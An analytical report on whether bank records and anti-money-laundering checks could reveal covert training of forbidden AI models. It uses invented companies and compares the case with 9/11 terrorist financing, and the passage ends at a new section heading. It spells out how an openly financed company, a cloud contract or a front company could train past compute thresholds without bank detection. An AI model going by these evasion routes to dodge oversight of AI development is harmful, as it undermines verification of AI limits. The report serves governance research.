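# What financial intelligence can and cannot detect when a legitimate business pays for covert AI training

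## Covert AI training and the records financial investigators use

Financial intelligence is information about suspected crime or security threats that investigators draw from payment, account and ownership records. Police and security services use it against money launderers, sanctions evaders and people who fund terrorism. Researchers who design international limits on artificial intelligence have proposed also using it to detect covert training projects, in which someone secretly trains an AI model although a law or agreement forbids the training or requires them to declare it. They reason that training a powerful model takes a lot of expensive hardware, and that buying it leaves records.

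A profitable company could buy 10,000 advanced AI chips and link them into a cluster, so that they can all work on one problem. It could order in its own name and pay from its usual bank account with money from lawful sales. The declared use, which it gives to its bank, its supplier and the regulator, would be ordinary business computing. Some months later, it could train a forbidden model on the same machines. Such an openly financed project would involve no false invoices, hidden partners or dirty money. The company would lie only about what the chips do after delivery.

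### What a training run uses up

The AI models at issue consist mostly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with new examples. This is all arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run.

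*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes later rounds of training on a finished model, so the definition also covers a company that downloads somebody else's model and trains it further.

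The draft compares clusters of different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which the draft sets at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's speed, and that chips reach half their rated speed in practice, so the two adjustments cancel. Ten thousand H100-equivalents then perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100,000 seconds, or 1.2 days.

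The cluster also needs electricity and people. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million, excluding the building and electricity. Skilled staff are harder to find than money. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication.

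Regulators focus mostly on chips because they are the easiest of these inputs to count and withhold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that frontier training requires computing power, that large clusters are easy to notice, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Chips also cannot be copied digitally, as data and algorithms can.

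But none of these purchases is unique to forbidden training. The same chips can train a new model, run a finished one for customers (inference), or do scientific simulation. Even with inspectors inside the building, monitoring under the draft treaty has to start by determining whether the chips are running old models or training new ones.

### Thresholds, in law and on paper

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which someone must declare, license or stop an activity. Scher and colleagues propose several in a draft agreement. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP would be illegal. Owners would also have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored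 facility, because 16 such chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The drafters set these limits low out of caution. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would have outlawed it. Other proposals allow larger training runs. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a threshold for outright prohibition, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

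The table compares the draft's thresholds with two others, both at 10²⁵. The last column applies the draft's assumptions about chip speed to the example cluster.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Effect above the line | Status in December 2026 | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | Proposal | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of older models | Proposal | 2.8 hours |
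| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban | Proposal | 1.2 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Duty to notify | Law | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Halt until a new department sets rules | Bill in committee | 12 days |

A company that owns this cluster for a year could cross the 10²⁵ threshold with about 3 percent of the year's capacity and use the other 97 percent exactly as it told its bank it would.

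Only the European threshold is law. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the provider shows otherwise, and the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The rule applies to companies that place models on the European market, and it does not prohibit training. A company that crossed the threshold, offered the model in Europe and did not notify the Commission would be running a covert training project in the sense used here, but a mild one.

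The United States has no federal limit on the size of a training run. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Of the proposed bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would change the most. It would halt the training of any system at or above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, and reckless violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A narrower bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

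Both are still bills, and they will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) finds the shape of any AI legislation still unclear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to keep its scope and timing uncertain. No international agreement caps training either, so the company in the example would break no training ban today. The rest of the argument concerns a rule that may be adopted later.

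### How a bank's checks work

Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require banks to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. When a company opens an account, the bank checks its registration and the people who sign for it, and identifies the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The bank then asks what the company does and where its money comes from. Sales revenue, loans and investors' capital are all acceptable sources if documents support them.

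After that, software compares the payments through the account with what the bank expects of such a customer, and staff look into the ones that stand out. One warning sign, according to *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024), is the rapid transfer of money through several channels, which may mean that someone wants to make it harder to trace.

If staff cannot explain a payment, the bank files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the country's financial intelligence unit. In the United States, this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Analysts at the unit compare it with reports from other banks, ownership registers and police data, and pass on anything that looks criminal to investigators with powers of search and arrest.

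*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a US case from the early 2010s in which a single suspicious activity report (SAR) from a bank led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million in criminal proceeds.

These duties apply only to certain businesses. The list of financial institutions in the US rules, which the New York City Bar Association (2024) reproduces, covers banks, securities brokers, money services businesses, casinos, card clubs, commodity brokers, mutual funds and telegraph companies. It does not include chip makers or cloud providers, so a company that sells 10,000 AI chips does not have to file a report under these rules, even though it knows far more than any bank about what the customer might do with them.

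The system is also designed to find money that comes from crime. Money laundering requires a predicate offence, the underlying crime that produced the money. In the bribery case, that crime was bribery. The company with the cluster got its money legally, and its offence, if a law makes covert training one, comes after the payment and is funded by it. If the company later sold access to the forbidden model, that income could count as criminal proceeds, but on a bank statement it would look like any other software revenue.

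AML law does cover some clean money with a bad destination, through rules against terrorist financing and proliferation financing (paying for the making or buying of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons). The US reporting rule for banks also covers transactions with no apparent business or lawful purpose. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the superintelligence bill would forbid funding superintelligence as well as building it. Under such a law, the payment itself could become an offence for a bank to report. The bank would still have to notice it, though, and a cluster purchase by a company that needs computing has an apparent business purpose.

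### Origin, owner and purpose

A payer can hide where the money came from, who is really paying, or what the money is for. Different checks apply to each, though people often group all three as suspicious finance.

Drug traffickers hide the origin of their cash by moving it through restaurants, property deals or foreign accounts until it looks like income. Banks counter this by asking customers where their funds came from and by monitoring transactions, since moving money for no commercial reason produces odd patterns.

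A buyer under sanctions may have legitimate money, but suppliers are barred from selling to it, so it uses a front company that buys or pays on its behalf and conceals its identity. Investigators can detect this by searching for the beneficial owner. Front companies tend to be new, with little business history and directors who know little about the trade, and an analyst can see these signs in the records. Covert AI developers of this kind plausibly already exist on a large scale. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have likely brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

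The company in the example hides the purpose of its spending, but not the origin of its money or its owner. To check that purpose, the bank has little more than the customer's own account and whatever its staff know about the trade, because there is no equivalent of a company register for what spending is for. A bank officer can ask why a firm needs 10,000 chips, and the firm can answer that it wants to run AI models for its customers, as many firms now do.

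A state that trains a model through a front company conceals both the owner and the purpose, and an analyst who uncovers the owner will soon ask about the purpose. Financial checks can therefore expose a bad purpose when the offender has also lied about something else. A business that finances the training openly hides only the purpose from its bank, so analysts have no other lie to uncover.

### Who proposes financial intelligence for AI agreements

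Wasil and colleagues give the fullest account of how financial intelligence could help verify an AI agreement. They list ten verification methods, five of which a state can use without the suspect country's consent: financial intelligence, satellite imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring and customs data. In their scheme, banks would "flag large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware", watch transactions with known chip makers, and check financial data against customs data.

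They also list ways an adversary might defeat each method. For financial intelligence, they name shell corporations, which exist mainly on paper and hide their owners, and "other financial reporting evasion techniques". The entry does not include the simplest evasion, buying the chips openly and claiming they are for something else.

Scher and Thiergart cover financial intelligence in two sentences. They write that AI projects are very expensive, that covert ones "might leave a substantial money trail", and that intelligence work could focus on purchases of raw materials, chips and data centre components. They rate the method's feasibility as high and its lead time as under a year. The feasibility rating reflects how hard the method would be to set up, assuming political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. It does not estimate how many covert projects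 the method would find. They say they have low confidence in most of their ratings and have well-resourced states in mind as the violators.

Other sources vary in how much weight they give financial intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements in July 2026 and found financial intelligence in only the two already discussed. They list it as a way to track newly made chips, alongside chip registers and factory inspections, and not as a way to find hidden facilities. They give banks no role in the measures they consider sufficient to control new chips, which are following each chip from the factory, restricting transfers and controlling the factories. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues does not treat financial intelligence as a separate method, though it would let governments use "sales records and other financial information from chip distributors" to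 locate clusters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions banks only as a precedent. Just as banks must verify identities to prevent money laundering, compute providers might check that a developer has notified the authorities before selling it a large amount of computing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more favorable, calling financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to uncovering training spread across many sites.

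The proposals are right that a $300 million chip purchase leaves a trail, and a government could use bank records to list most of the buyers who had made one. Using that list to find covert AI training is harder.

### The argument against, in steps

The case against relying on financial intelligence here has five steps, some based on published material and others on inference. No proposal discussed above includes all five.

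1. *AML checks mainly look for hidden origins and hidden owners.* The published rules support this, with the exceptions for terrorist and proliferation financing and for payments with no apparent purpose.
2. *An openly financed project hides neither.* This is true by definition, because the example stipulates it. How many real violators would behave this way is a separate matter.
3. *Payment records do not show what a buyer does with its chips.* The published premise is more general: according to *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, nobody can definitively identify a financial crime from transaction data alone. Applying it to AI chips is inference, and rests on the fact that one invoice covers permitted and forbidden uses alike.
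4. *Many lawful companies make the same purchase.* A warning sign is worth something only if it has a high likelihood ratio, which means that it appears much more often with offenders than with innocent parties. If nearly every buyer of a large cluster is innocent and buys it the same way, the purchase has a ratio close to one. This too is inference. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drawing more than 10 megawatts, which suggests a crowd, although the estimate covers data centres of every kind.
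5. *So financial intelligence alone will not tell an openly financed project from an ordinary customer.* The conclusion is inference, and the word "alone" carries a lot of it.

A single invoice cannot reveal covert AI training, but a defender of financial intelligence could argue that two years of a company's payments might, since they include electricity, cooling, salaries, data and software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing power on weather simulations. That claim is odd, but recognizing this requires knowing what AI companies do and what weather simulation needs, and bank records contain neither. A company could also choose a less conspicuous cover story.

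The claim about lawful buyers weakens as clusters grow. Many companies might want 1,000 chips, but very few can pay for 100,000, so a regulator could question each of those few without needing a warning sign. At that size, bank records would identify the buyers, and inspectors would have to detect covert training by checking what computations the chips have performed, which specialists call workload verification.

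## What the payment trail shows when an ordinary company buys a training cluster

Ostrey Software is an invented company that sells logistics software to retailers. It has sales of $3 billion a year and has used the same American bank for twelve years. It wants to buy a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and it tells its bank, its suppliers and the regulator that the machines will run AI models for its retail customers. They will do that for most of the year, but for about twelve days they will train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which a future US law forbids in this scenario.

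The price is uncertain. At the 2025 H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost $312.5 million. A buyer in 2026 would more likely choose newer chips, but sellers rarely publish prices for large orders. One retail price comes from Mynavi News' *デスクトップで使えるNVVIDIA GB300 with 748GBメモリ。デルから23,531,150円で受注開始* (2026), which reports that Dell began taking orders in August for a desktop workstation with a single Nvidia GB300 chip. It costs 23,531,150 yen, or about $150,000 at an assumed 155 yen to the dollar. If that chip counts as roughly two and a half H100s, matching Ostrey's cluster would take 4,000 workstations and cost about $600 million. Ostrey could afford either amount, but $312.5 million is the better estimate, because a company wouldn't build a cluster from desktop workstations, and their price also covers cooling, storage and a second graphics card.

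### What each record contains

The trail starts with the account Ostrey opened twelve years ago, when its bank made the usual checks and recorded what payments to expect.

Ostrey orders 1,250 servers with eight chips each. The order, which gives the model, quantity and delivery address, goes to the server maker, and the bank gets only an instruction to pay. A payment message carries the payer's name, address and account, the payee's name and account, the amount, the date and a free-text field, which holds 140 characters in the usual international formats. Companies generally put an invoice number there. If the money crosses a border, any banks in between see the message but don't know either party.

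US banks have to pass on identifying details with transfers of $3,000 or more. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed a much lower threshold for cross-border payments but has withdrawn the plan, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A payment the size of Ostrey's already exceeds the existing threshold, so the change would only have told investigators more about who sends small sums abroad.

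Banks see more when they finance the trade itself. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents agreed documents, usually an invoice and proof of shipment, so a clerk would see that the goods are 1,250 AI servers but not how the buyer will use them. Most trade, around 80 percent by a common industry estimate, is instead done on open account. The seller ships the goods, sends an invoice and waits for an ordinary transfer, and the bank sees no documents describing the goods. A large customer with good credit would probably get open account terms, perhaps after a deposit.

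Ostrey might prefer to borrow. In a chip-backed loan, the lender can seize and sell the servers if the borrower stops paying. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, announced a $2.3 billion loan of this kind in 2023 and another of $2.6 billion in July 2025, so the request would not seem strange to a lender.

The lender would know more than any other financial firm involved. It would ask for the purchase order, the location of the servers, proof of insurance and, because chips lose value quickly, a forecast of the income that will repay the loan. A US lender would normally also file a public notice of its claim, which an investigator could find by searching for the borrower's name. But the lender mainly wants to know whether the servers will earn enough, and twelve days of forbidden training would reduce a year's income by about 3 percent. Private credit funds, which lend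 investors' money, are not on the list of businesses that must file SARs under the US rules described earlier.

Some borrowers use a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists for one deal. In October 2025, Meta moved its Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana into a $27 billion joint venture and agreed to rent the site back. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of the venture. Ostrey's SPV would buy the servers, borrow against them and lease them to Ostrey. The SPV's bank would see a new company with no staff and no trading history spend $312.5 million within weeks of opening an account. Those facts alone would suggest a shell company, but the contracts name Ostrey as the tenant and identify the lenders and shareholders, so bank staff could connect the SPV to them fairly easily.

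The remaining records are smaller and more routine. The table uses round, assumed prices for everything except the servers. The last row is an alternative to the others.

| Record | Rough size | Who knows the detail | What Ostrey's bank receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server order | $312.5 million | Server maker: model, number, delivery address | Payee, amount, invoice number |
| Data-centre rent | $22 million a year, at $180 per kilowatt a month | Landlord: space, power and cooling capacity | Payee and monthly amount |
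| Electricity | $7 million a year, at $80 per megawatt-hour | Utility or landlord: meter readings | Payee and monthly amount |
| Salaries of 20 engineers | $8 million a year | Ostrey and its payroll company: job titles, contracts | A monthly total, or names and amounts |
| Cloud contract instead | $8.4 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, at $3 per chip-hour | Cloud provider: chips, hours, network | A larger bill from a familiar payee |

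The cloud contract leaves the least evidence in bank records. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2.8 million chip-hours on H100s, but a company the size of Ostrey probably already pays a cloud provider every month, so the run would appear as one or two larger payments. The provider would know much more than a seller of servers would, because the machines stay in its building.

US banks have had recent instructions on payroll records. Mondaq's *FinCEN, FDIC, OCC, And NCUA Issue Joint Advisory On Unlawful Employment* describes 18 red flags that FinCEN and three banking regulators issued in June 2026. In one typical scheme, a labor broker takes an employer's money through a shell company and pays the workers informally, with no tax withheld. The red flags for corporate customers cover agriculture, construction, domestic service, hospitality and staffing. Ostrey, by contrast, pays its engineers ordinary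 salaries and withholds tax.

### The routine checks

Ostrey is a real company with genuine documents, so it passes the identity check. Beneficial ownership rules require a bank to identify everyone who holds 25 percent or more of a corporate customer, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. Ostrey truthfully names its founder, who owns 40 percent, and its chief executive. Banks may generally rely on what a customer tells them about its ownership unless facts reasonably call it into question, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*.

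If Ostrey opens a second account for the project, the bank does not have to ask again who owns the company. FinCEN relaxed that duty in February 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) describes a November proposal to make the relief permanent. Banks would still have to check again if they learned something that cast doubt on the earlier answers. The FDIC (2026), which insures US bank deposits, welcomed the proposal as a way for banks to focus on the greatest threats. The proposal concerns customers' owners and how banks identify them, so it would not help with a customer whose owners are well known.

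Ostrey can document the source of funds just as easily, with audited sales or, if it borrows, a loan agreement. The bank also compares the names of Ostrey, its owners and the server maker with sanctions lists. Those lists contain people, companies, ships and other named targets, so checking names against them can't detect a forbidden use of computers.

Reporting thresholds do not help. Ostrey's $312.5 million server order is far above the $5,000 floor for a mandatory SAR, but size alone does not require the bank to file one. Large cash transactions need a separate report, and Ostrey pays nothing in cash. Launderers often split payments to stay below a threshold, which is a warning sign, but Ostrey has no reason to do this.

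The purchase does trigger the check against the customer's usual pattern. Ostrey has never paid anyone more than $40 million, so the bank's software raises an alert and an analyst opens the file. The bank then has to decide whether the purchase is suspicious.

Most of the signs that usually settle this are missing. Mondaq, a legal news site, summarizes a FinCEN analysis from August 2026 that covers 67,540 reports of possible human smuggling. Money services businesses filed about 97 percent of them, citing no verifiable family link between sender and recipient in 57 percent of cases, money flows outside typical patterns in 39 percent, and payments split to avoid record-keeping in 11 percent. Only the unusual flow applies to Ostrey. The size of the payment would not stop a bank from reporting it, since several of the banks' reports in that analysis involved transactions of more than $100 million.

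### "No business or apparent lawful purpose"

The US reporting rule gives defenders of financial intelligence a good textual argument, because it covers a transaction's purpose as well as dirty money. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves money from illegal activities or is meant to evade the bank-secrecy rules. The rule also covers a transaction that "has no business or apparent lawful purpose" or that is out of character for that customer, but only if the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation for the transaction after examining the available facts", which include its "background and possible purpose".

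FinCEN kept this clause in 1996 over the objections of commenters who did not want to report payments they could not definitively link to wrongdoing. Its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) explains that money laundering consists of apparently lawful steps, such as opening accounts and wiring funds, taken for an unlawful purpose. That fairly describes what Ostrey does.

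When a software company pays for servers, the payment matches a real purchase, whereas a launderer's transfers tend to have no commercial reason that an analyst can find.

The clause can still be read very broadly. *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act*, a critique by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that many if not most innocent payments of $5,000 meet the test, because such a payment is unusual for most customers and the bank seldom knows the reason for it. On this reading, Ostrey's payment would certainly qualify. The early figures give the ACLU some support. It counts 110,000 reports in the eighteen months from April 1996, or about 73,000 a year, while FinCEN had expected 15,000 a year. The ACLU's total may, however, include reports that other agencies' rules required.

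But this reading of the text gives too little weight to the words about examining the facts. A bank that never asked has not examined them. FinCEN's notice explains that "reason to suspect" was meant to require some due diligence, and that the bank's knowledge of its customer may explain a payment that would otherwise be suspicious. With $312.5 million at stake, Ostrey's bank will ask for an explanation and Ostrey will give one.

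Under this wording, one reasonable explanation is enough. The bank does not have to prove it or rule out every alternative, but the explanation must fit the facts. If a dental supplier with $5 million in annual sales ordered the same cluster, its bank would struggle to find a reasonable explanation, and FinCEN lists payments "not commensurate with the stated business" among those that call for judgement. A company that refused to provide information needed for the bank's records would also invite a report.

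Ostrey's explanation is plausible. It has retail customers who want AI features, and it can produce their contracts. Other businesses are making similar purchases. Dell Technologies claimed in October 2026 that more than 6,500 customers had adopted its AI systems built with Nvidia, up from 5,000 a quarter earlier. Most of them presumably bought far less than Ostrey, but these purchases make its explanation sound normal. The analyst records the explanation and closes the alert.

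FinCEN's notice says that a bank should also file a report when a customer provides information that the bank "determines to be false". Ostrey has misled its bank by omission, since the servers will do what it said for about 97 percent of the year. The bank would have to detect the other 3 percent from its own records, and its staff may never have visited the building where the servers are. If a former engineer or a regulator alerted the bank, Ostrey's explanation would no longer be reasonable and the bank would have to report. The clause therefore lets a bank pass on outside evidence about a customer's purpose, but gives it no means of finding that evidence.

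FinCEN's original proposal also covered transactions in which that "class of customer" would not normally engage, but FinCEN deleted the phrase because commenters worried that banks would end up comparing groups of people by their personal characteristics. Ostrey's bank therefore only has to compare Ostrey's transactions with Ostrey's own normal activity. An analyst may also compare Ostrey with other logistics software companies, which might show that its cluster is several times larger than any of theirs, but the rule does not require this.

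A cautious bank could still report the purchase voluntarily. The rule allows this whenever a bank believes that a suspicious transaction is relevant to a possible violation of any law or regulation, and it protects the bank from liability for reporting. FinCEN would then learn that a software company had bought $312.5 million of servers from a well-known manufacturer. That would be of little use by itself, but it could matter later because the bank must keep the supporting documents for five years and hand them over on request. An inspector who began to suspect Ostrey in the third year could quickly find its supplier, its lender and the dates of payment.

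The incentives for such extra reporting may weaken. FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026) summarises a rule proposed in April. Under it, if a bank had properly established its AML programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running that programme. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), the proposal also accepts that institutions cannot detect and report all potentially illicit transactions. A bank that asked Ostrey a sensible question and recorded a sensible answer would face little risk of action from its regulator.

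### The same order from a front company

Lindmar Trading, another invented company, also wants to buy 10,000 H100-equivalents. It was registered four months ago in a third country and has one director, a rented address and no sales. It is buying for a customer that suppliers are not allowed to serve.

| Check | Ostrey | Lindmar |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Passes | Passes, because the registration is genuine |
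| Beneficial owner | Passes | Passes on paper, because the director claims to own everything |
| Source of funds | Passes | Fires: no sales, and money arrives from unrelated companies |
| Sanctions lists | Passes | Passes until someone traces the real buyer |
| Reporting thresholds | No warning sign | Fires only if it splits payments to avoid them |
| Usual pattern | Fires, then the explanation settles it | Fires: the order dwarfs its declared turnover |
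| Purpose and explanation | Passes | Fires unless its documents convince the bank |

The beneficial ownership check may well miss Lindmar at first. The National Law Review's account of the rule distinguishes verifying a person's identity from establishing that the person owns or controls the company. Lindmar's director has a real passport, and the bank may accept his word about ownership unless it has reason to doubt him.

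Lindmar's funding gives the bank a reason to question the director's claim. Lindmar has no income, so the $312.5 million has to come from somewhere else, perhaps through several trading companies in the weeks before the order. FinCEN's 1996 notice lists, among the patterns that call for judgement, accounts through which money from several places keeps passing for no obvious commercial reason. Once the bank sees this, it can't simply accept the claim and has to ask who is really paying. If it catches a false answer, it has grounds for a report.

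Banks do not always get that far. In May 2026, FinCEN issued an alert about companies that sell oil and buy weapons for Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. National Law Review's *FinCEN's IRGC Alert* says that banks usually see an unremarkable-looking corporate customer, whose payments or documents raise questions only for staff who know what to look for. Some of the intermediaries help unknowingly because they accept documents at face value. A patient sponsor could also give Lindmar two years of real trade before it orders any chips, which would weaken most of the signs in the table. The published cases of chip smuggling through front companies, covered later in this report, show how often buyers build up that kind of history first.

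Lindmar also resembles Ostrey's SPV. Both are new, have no staff, get their money from others and make a single enormous purchase. A bank that treated every such company as suspect would block a lot of ordinary AI finance. It can tell the two apart by tracing their ownership and loans. The SPV's lead to known companies, while Lindmar's either can't be traced to anyone or lead to someone on a sanctions list.

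None of the signs that fire has anything to do with AI training. They would be the same if Lindmar were buying machine tools.

### If the training breaks no criminal law

If the United States signed an agreement limiting AI training but never wrote the limit into federal law, Ostrey's bank would have no federal offence to suspect in the training. The rule's clause on illegal money covers attempts to hide the "ownership, nature, source, location, or control" of illegal funds. FinCEN's notice limits the underlying illegality to violations of federal law or regulation, although a state offence can matter where it supports a federal one. Ostrey's money comes from software sales, and its training would break no federal rule. The bank could still report a payment it could not explain, because the clause on lawful purpose does not require it to identify an offence, but Ostrey's payment has an explanation.

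Suppose a federal regulation required companies to declare training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and fined those that didn't. A bank that suspected a breach could report it voluntarily, since a voluntary report can concern any law or regulation, but it would have less reason to think it had to. National banks also follow a parallel rule that their regulator, the OCC (1996), adopted alongside FinCEN's. It requires them to report known or suspected criminal offences, suspected money laundering and suspected bank-secrecy violations, and failing to file a declaration might be none of these.

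A criminal ban, such as the one in the superintelligence bill before Congress, which carries prison terms, would make the OCC's rule relevant. Lawmakers could go further and add a clause to FinCEN's rule for banks, taken from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by mutual funds of suspicious transactions*. That rule's fourth clause covers the use of a fund "to facilitate criminal activity". The same wording in the bank rule would fit Ostrey's payment well, because the transfer buys the machines used to commit the offence. The bank would still need some reason to suspect the training, and neither the offence nor the new clause would give it one.

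Timing is also a problem, and no wording of the rule can fix it. Ostrey pays for its servers before it trains anything, and its managers might not yet have decided to. They could buy the cluster in good faith in January, run customers' models on it until autumn, and then choose to train a forbidden model because a competitor had pulled ahead. Their statements to the bank would have been true, and the purchase records could not show a plan they had not yet made.

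Later payments might, in principle, help reveal the training, since rent, electricity and salaries continue through the autumn. A criminal ban would help in a different way, by giving FinCEN an offence to write red flags for, as FinCEN has done for unlawful employment and human smuggling. Those red flags came from thousands of reports and from schemes that investigators already understood, and covert AI training has no comparable record of past cases. The closest precedents are terrorist and weapons financing, where governments asked banks to look for a bad purpose behind money that often came from legal sources.

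## What happened when banks were asked to find bad purposes behind clean money

After 2001, the US government asked banks to look for terrorists among customers whose payments seemed ordinary. Governments later made a similar request about buyers of weapons parts. Nobody asked Japanese banks in the early 1990s to look for nerve gas, or Volkswagen's banks to look for software that cheated emissions tests. But Aum Shinrikyo and Volkswagen were legally registered organisations with large lawful incomes, so they resemble Ostrey more closely than a hijacker does.

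### The 11 September hijackers

Nineteen members of al Qaeda hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 and killed nearly 3,000 people. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* puts the cost of the plot at between $400,000 and $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' accounts at US banks. Roth, Greenburg and Wille wrote it as staff members of the national commission that investigated the attacks. The commissioners did not formally approve the text, but the staff had the bank statements, the transfer records and the FBI's analysis.

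*The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, an appendix by the 9/11 Commission, gives the fullest account of the payments. Wire transfers from abroad brought in about $130,000, and the rest came in as cash and traveller's cheques, or through bank cards that drew on foreign accounts. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai, sent $119,500 of the wired money in six transfers between April and September 2000. The largest was for $70,000, and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, was unhappy when he heard about it because he thought such a large sum would alert the security services. Ali had not worried, since computer companies in Dubai often moved such amounts.

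Ali did use aliases for most of the transfers, and he handed over cash at an exchange house that asked for no identification. The hijackers opened their US accounts in their own names and showed their passports. They made occasional large deposits and then many small withdrawals, as foreign students often do, and paid for flying lessons, rent, cars and food. In June 2001, however, a SunTrust branch in Florida refused to cash a $2,180 cheque for Marwan al Shehhi, whose identity documents had different addresses, and the manager warned other branches to watch the account for fraud.

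No bank filed a suspicious activity report on any of the nineteen hijackers before the attacks revealed the plot. The 9/11 Commission staff's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States* concludes in its chapter on banks that "even with benefit of hindsight, none of them should have". The staff knew every name and date but found nothing in the accounts that a careful bank should have reported.

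The FBI later found that the hijackers' banking shared a pattern of coming into branches in groups, claiming to be students, spending heavily on flight schools and air fares, and receiving wires from the United Arab Emirates. The commission's staff thought this profile might catch an exact copy of the plot, but that the next plot would probably look different. The New York Clearing House, a consortium of very large banks, worked with government investigators for two years on a general profile of a terrorist customer and concluded that one could not be made.

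Fund-raising for terrorist groups does look different in bank records, because the sums are often much larger and the money goes abroad. The Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that the US government designated a terrorist supporter in 2002, sent $3.2 million overseas in 1999 and $3.7 million in 2000, much of it to places at war. Any bank could see that pattern, but honest aid charities produce it too. A corrupt charity would probably divert the money only after it had reached an office overseas, where the American bank could not follow it. The staff therefore expected a competent fund-raiser to escape notice as well. The pattern has a high likelihood ratio if the bank compares the charity with all its customers, but a ratio near one if it compares the charity with other charities in war zones. A 10,000-chip order has the same weakness, because it sets Ostrey apart from most software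 companies but not from other companies that buy large clusters.

The commission's staff say terrorist payments escape banks' notice either because the sums are small or because the payments fit what the bank expects of the customer. The first reason doesn't apply to Ostrey's $312.5 million server order. It cost more than 600 times as much as the whole plot, and a bank would certainly notice it. But the second reason does apply once Ostrey has explained the order.

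Bank records were very useful in one situation, when investigators already had a name. In August 2001, US agencies had reason to believe that two al Qaeda operatives, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks, and on 27 August al Hazmi used his debit card to buy seats on the plane he helped hijack. The FBI had no quick way to search thousands of banks for a customer. After the attacks, Congress created one in section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets the Treasury require banks to check their records for a named person. An agent told the 9/11 Commission staff about a terrorism case in which ordinary methods had found two accounts and the new search found 19 more.

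### Parts for weapons programmes

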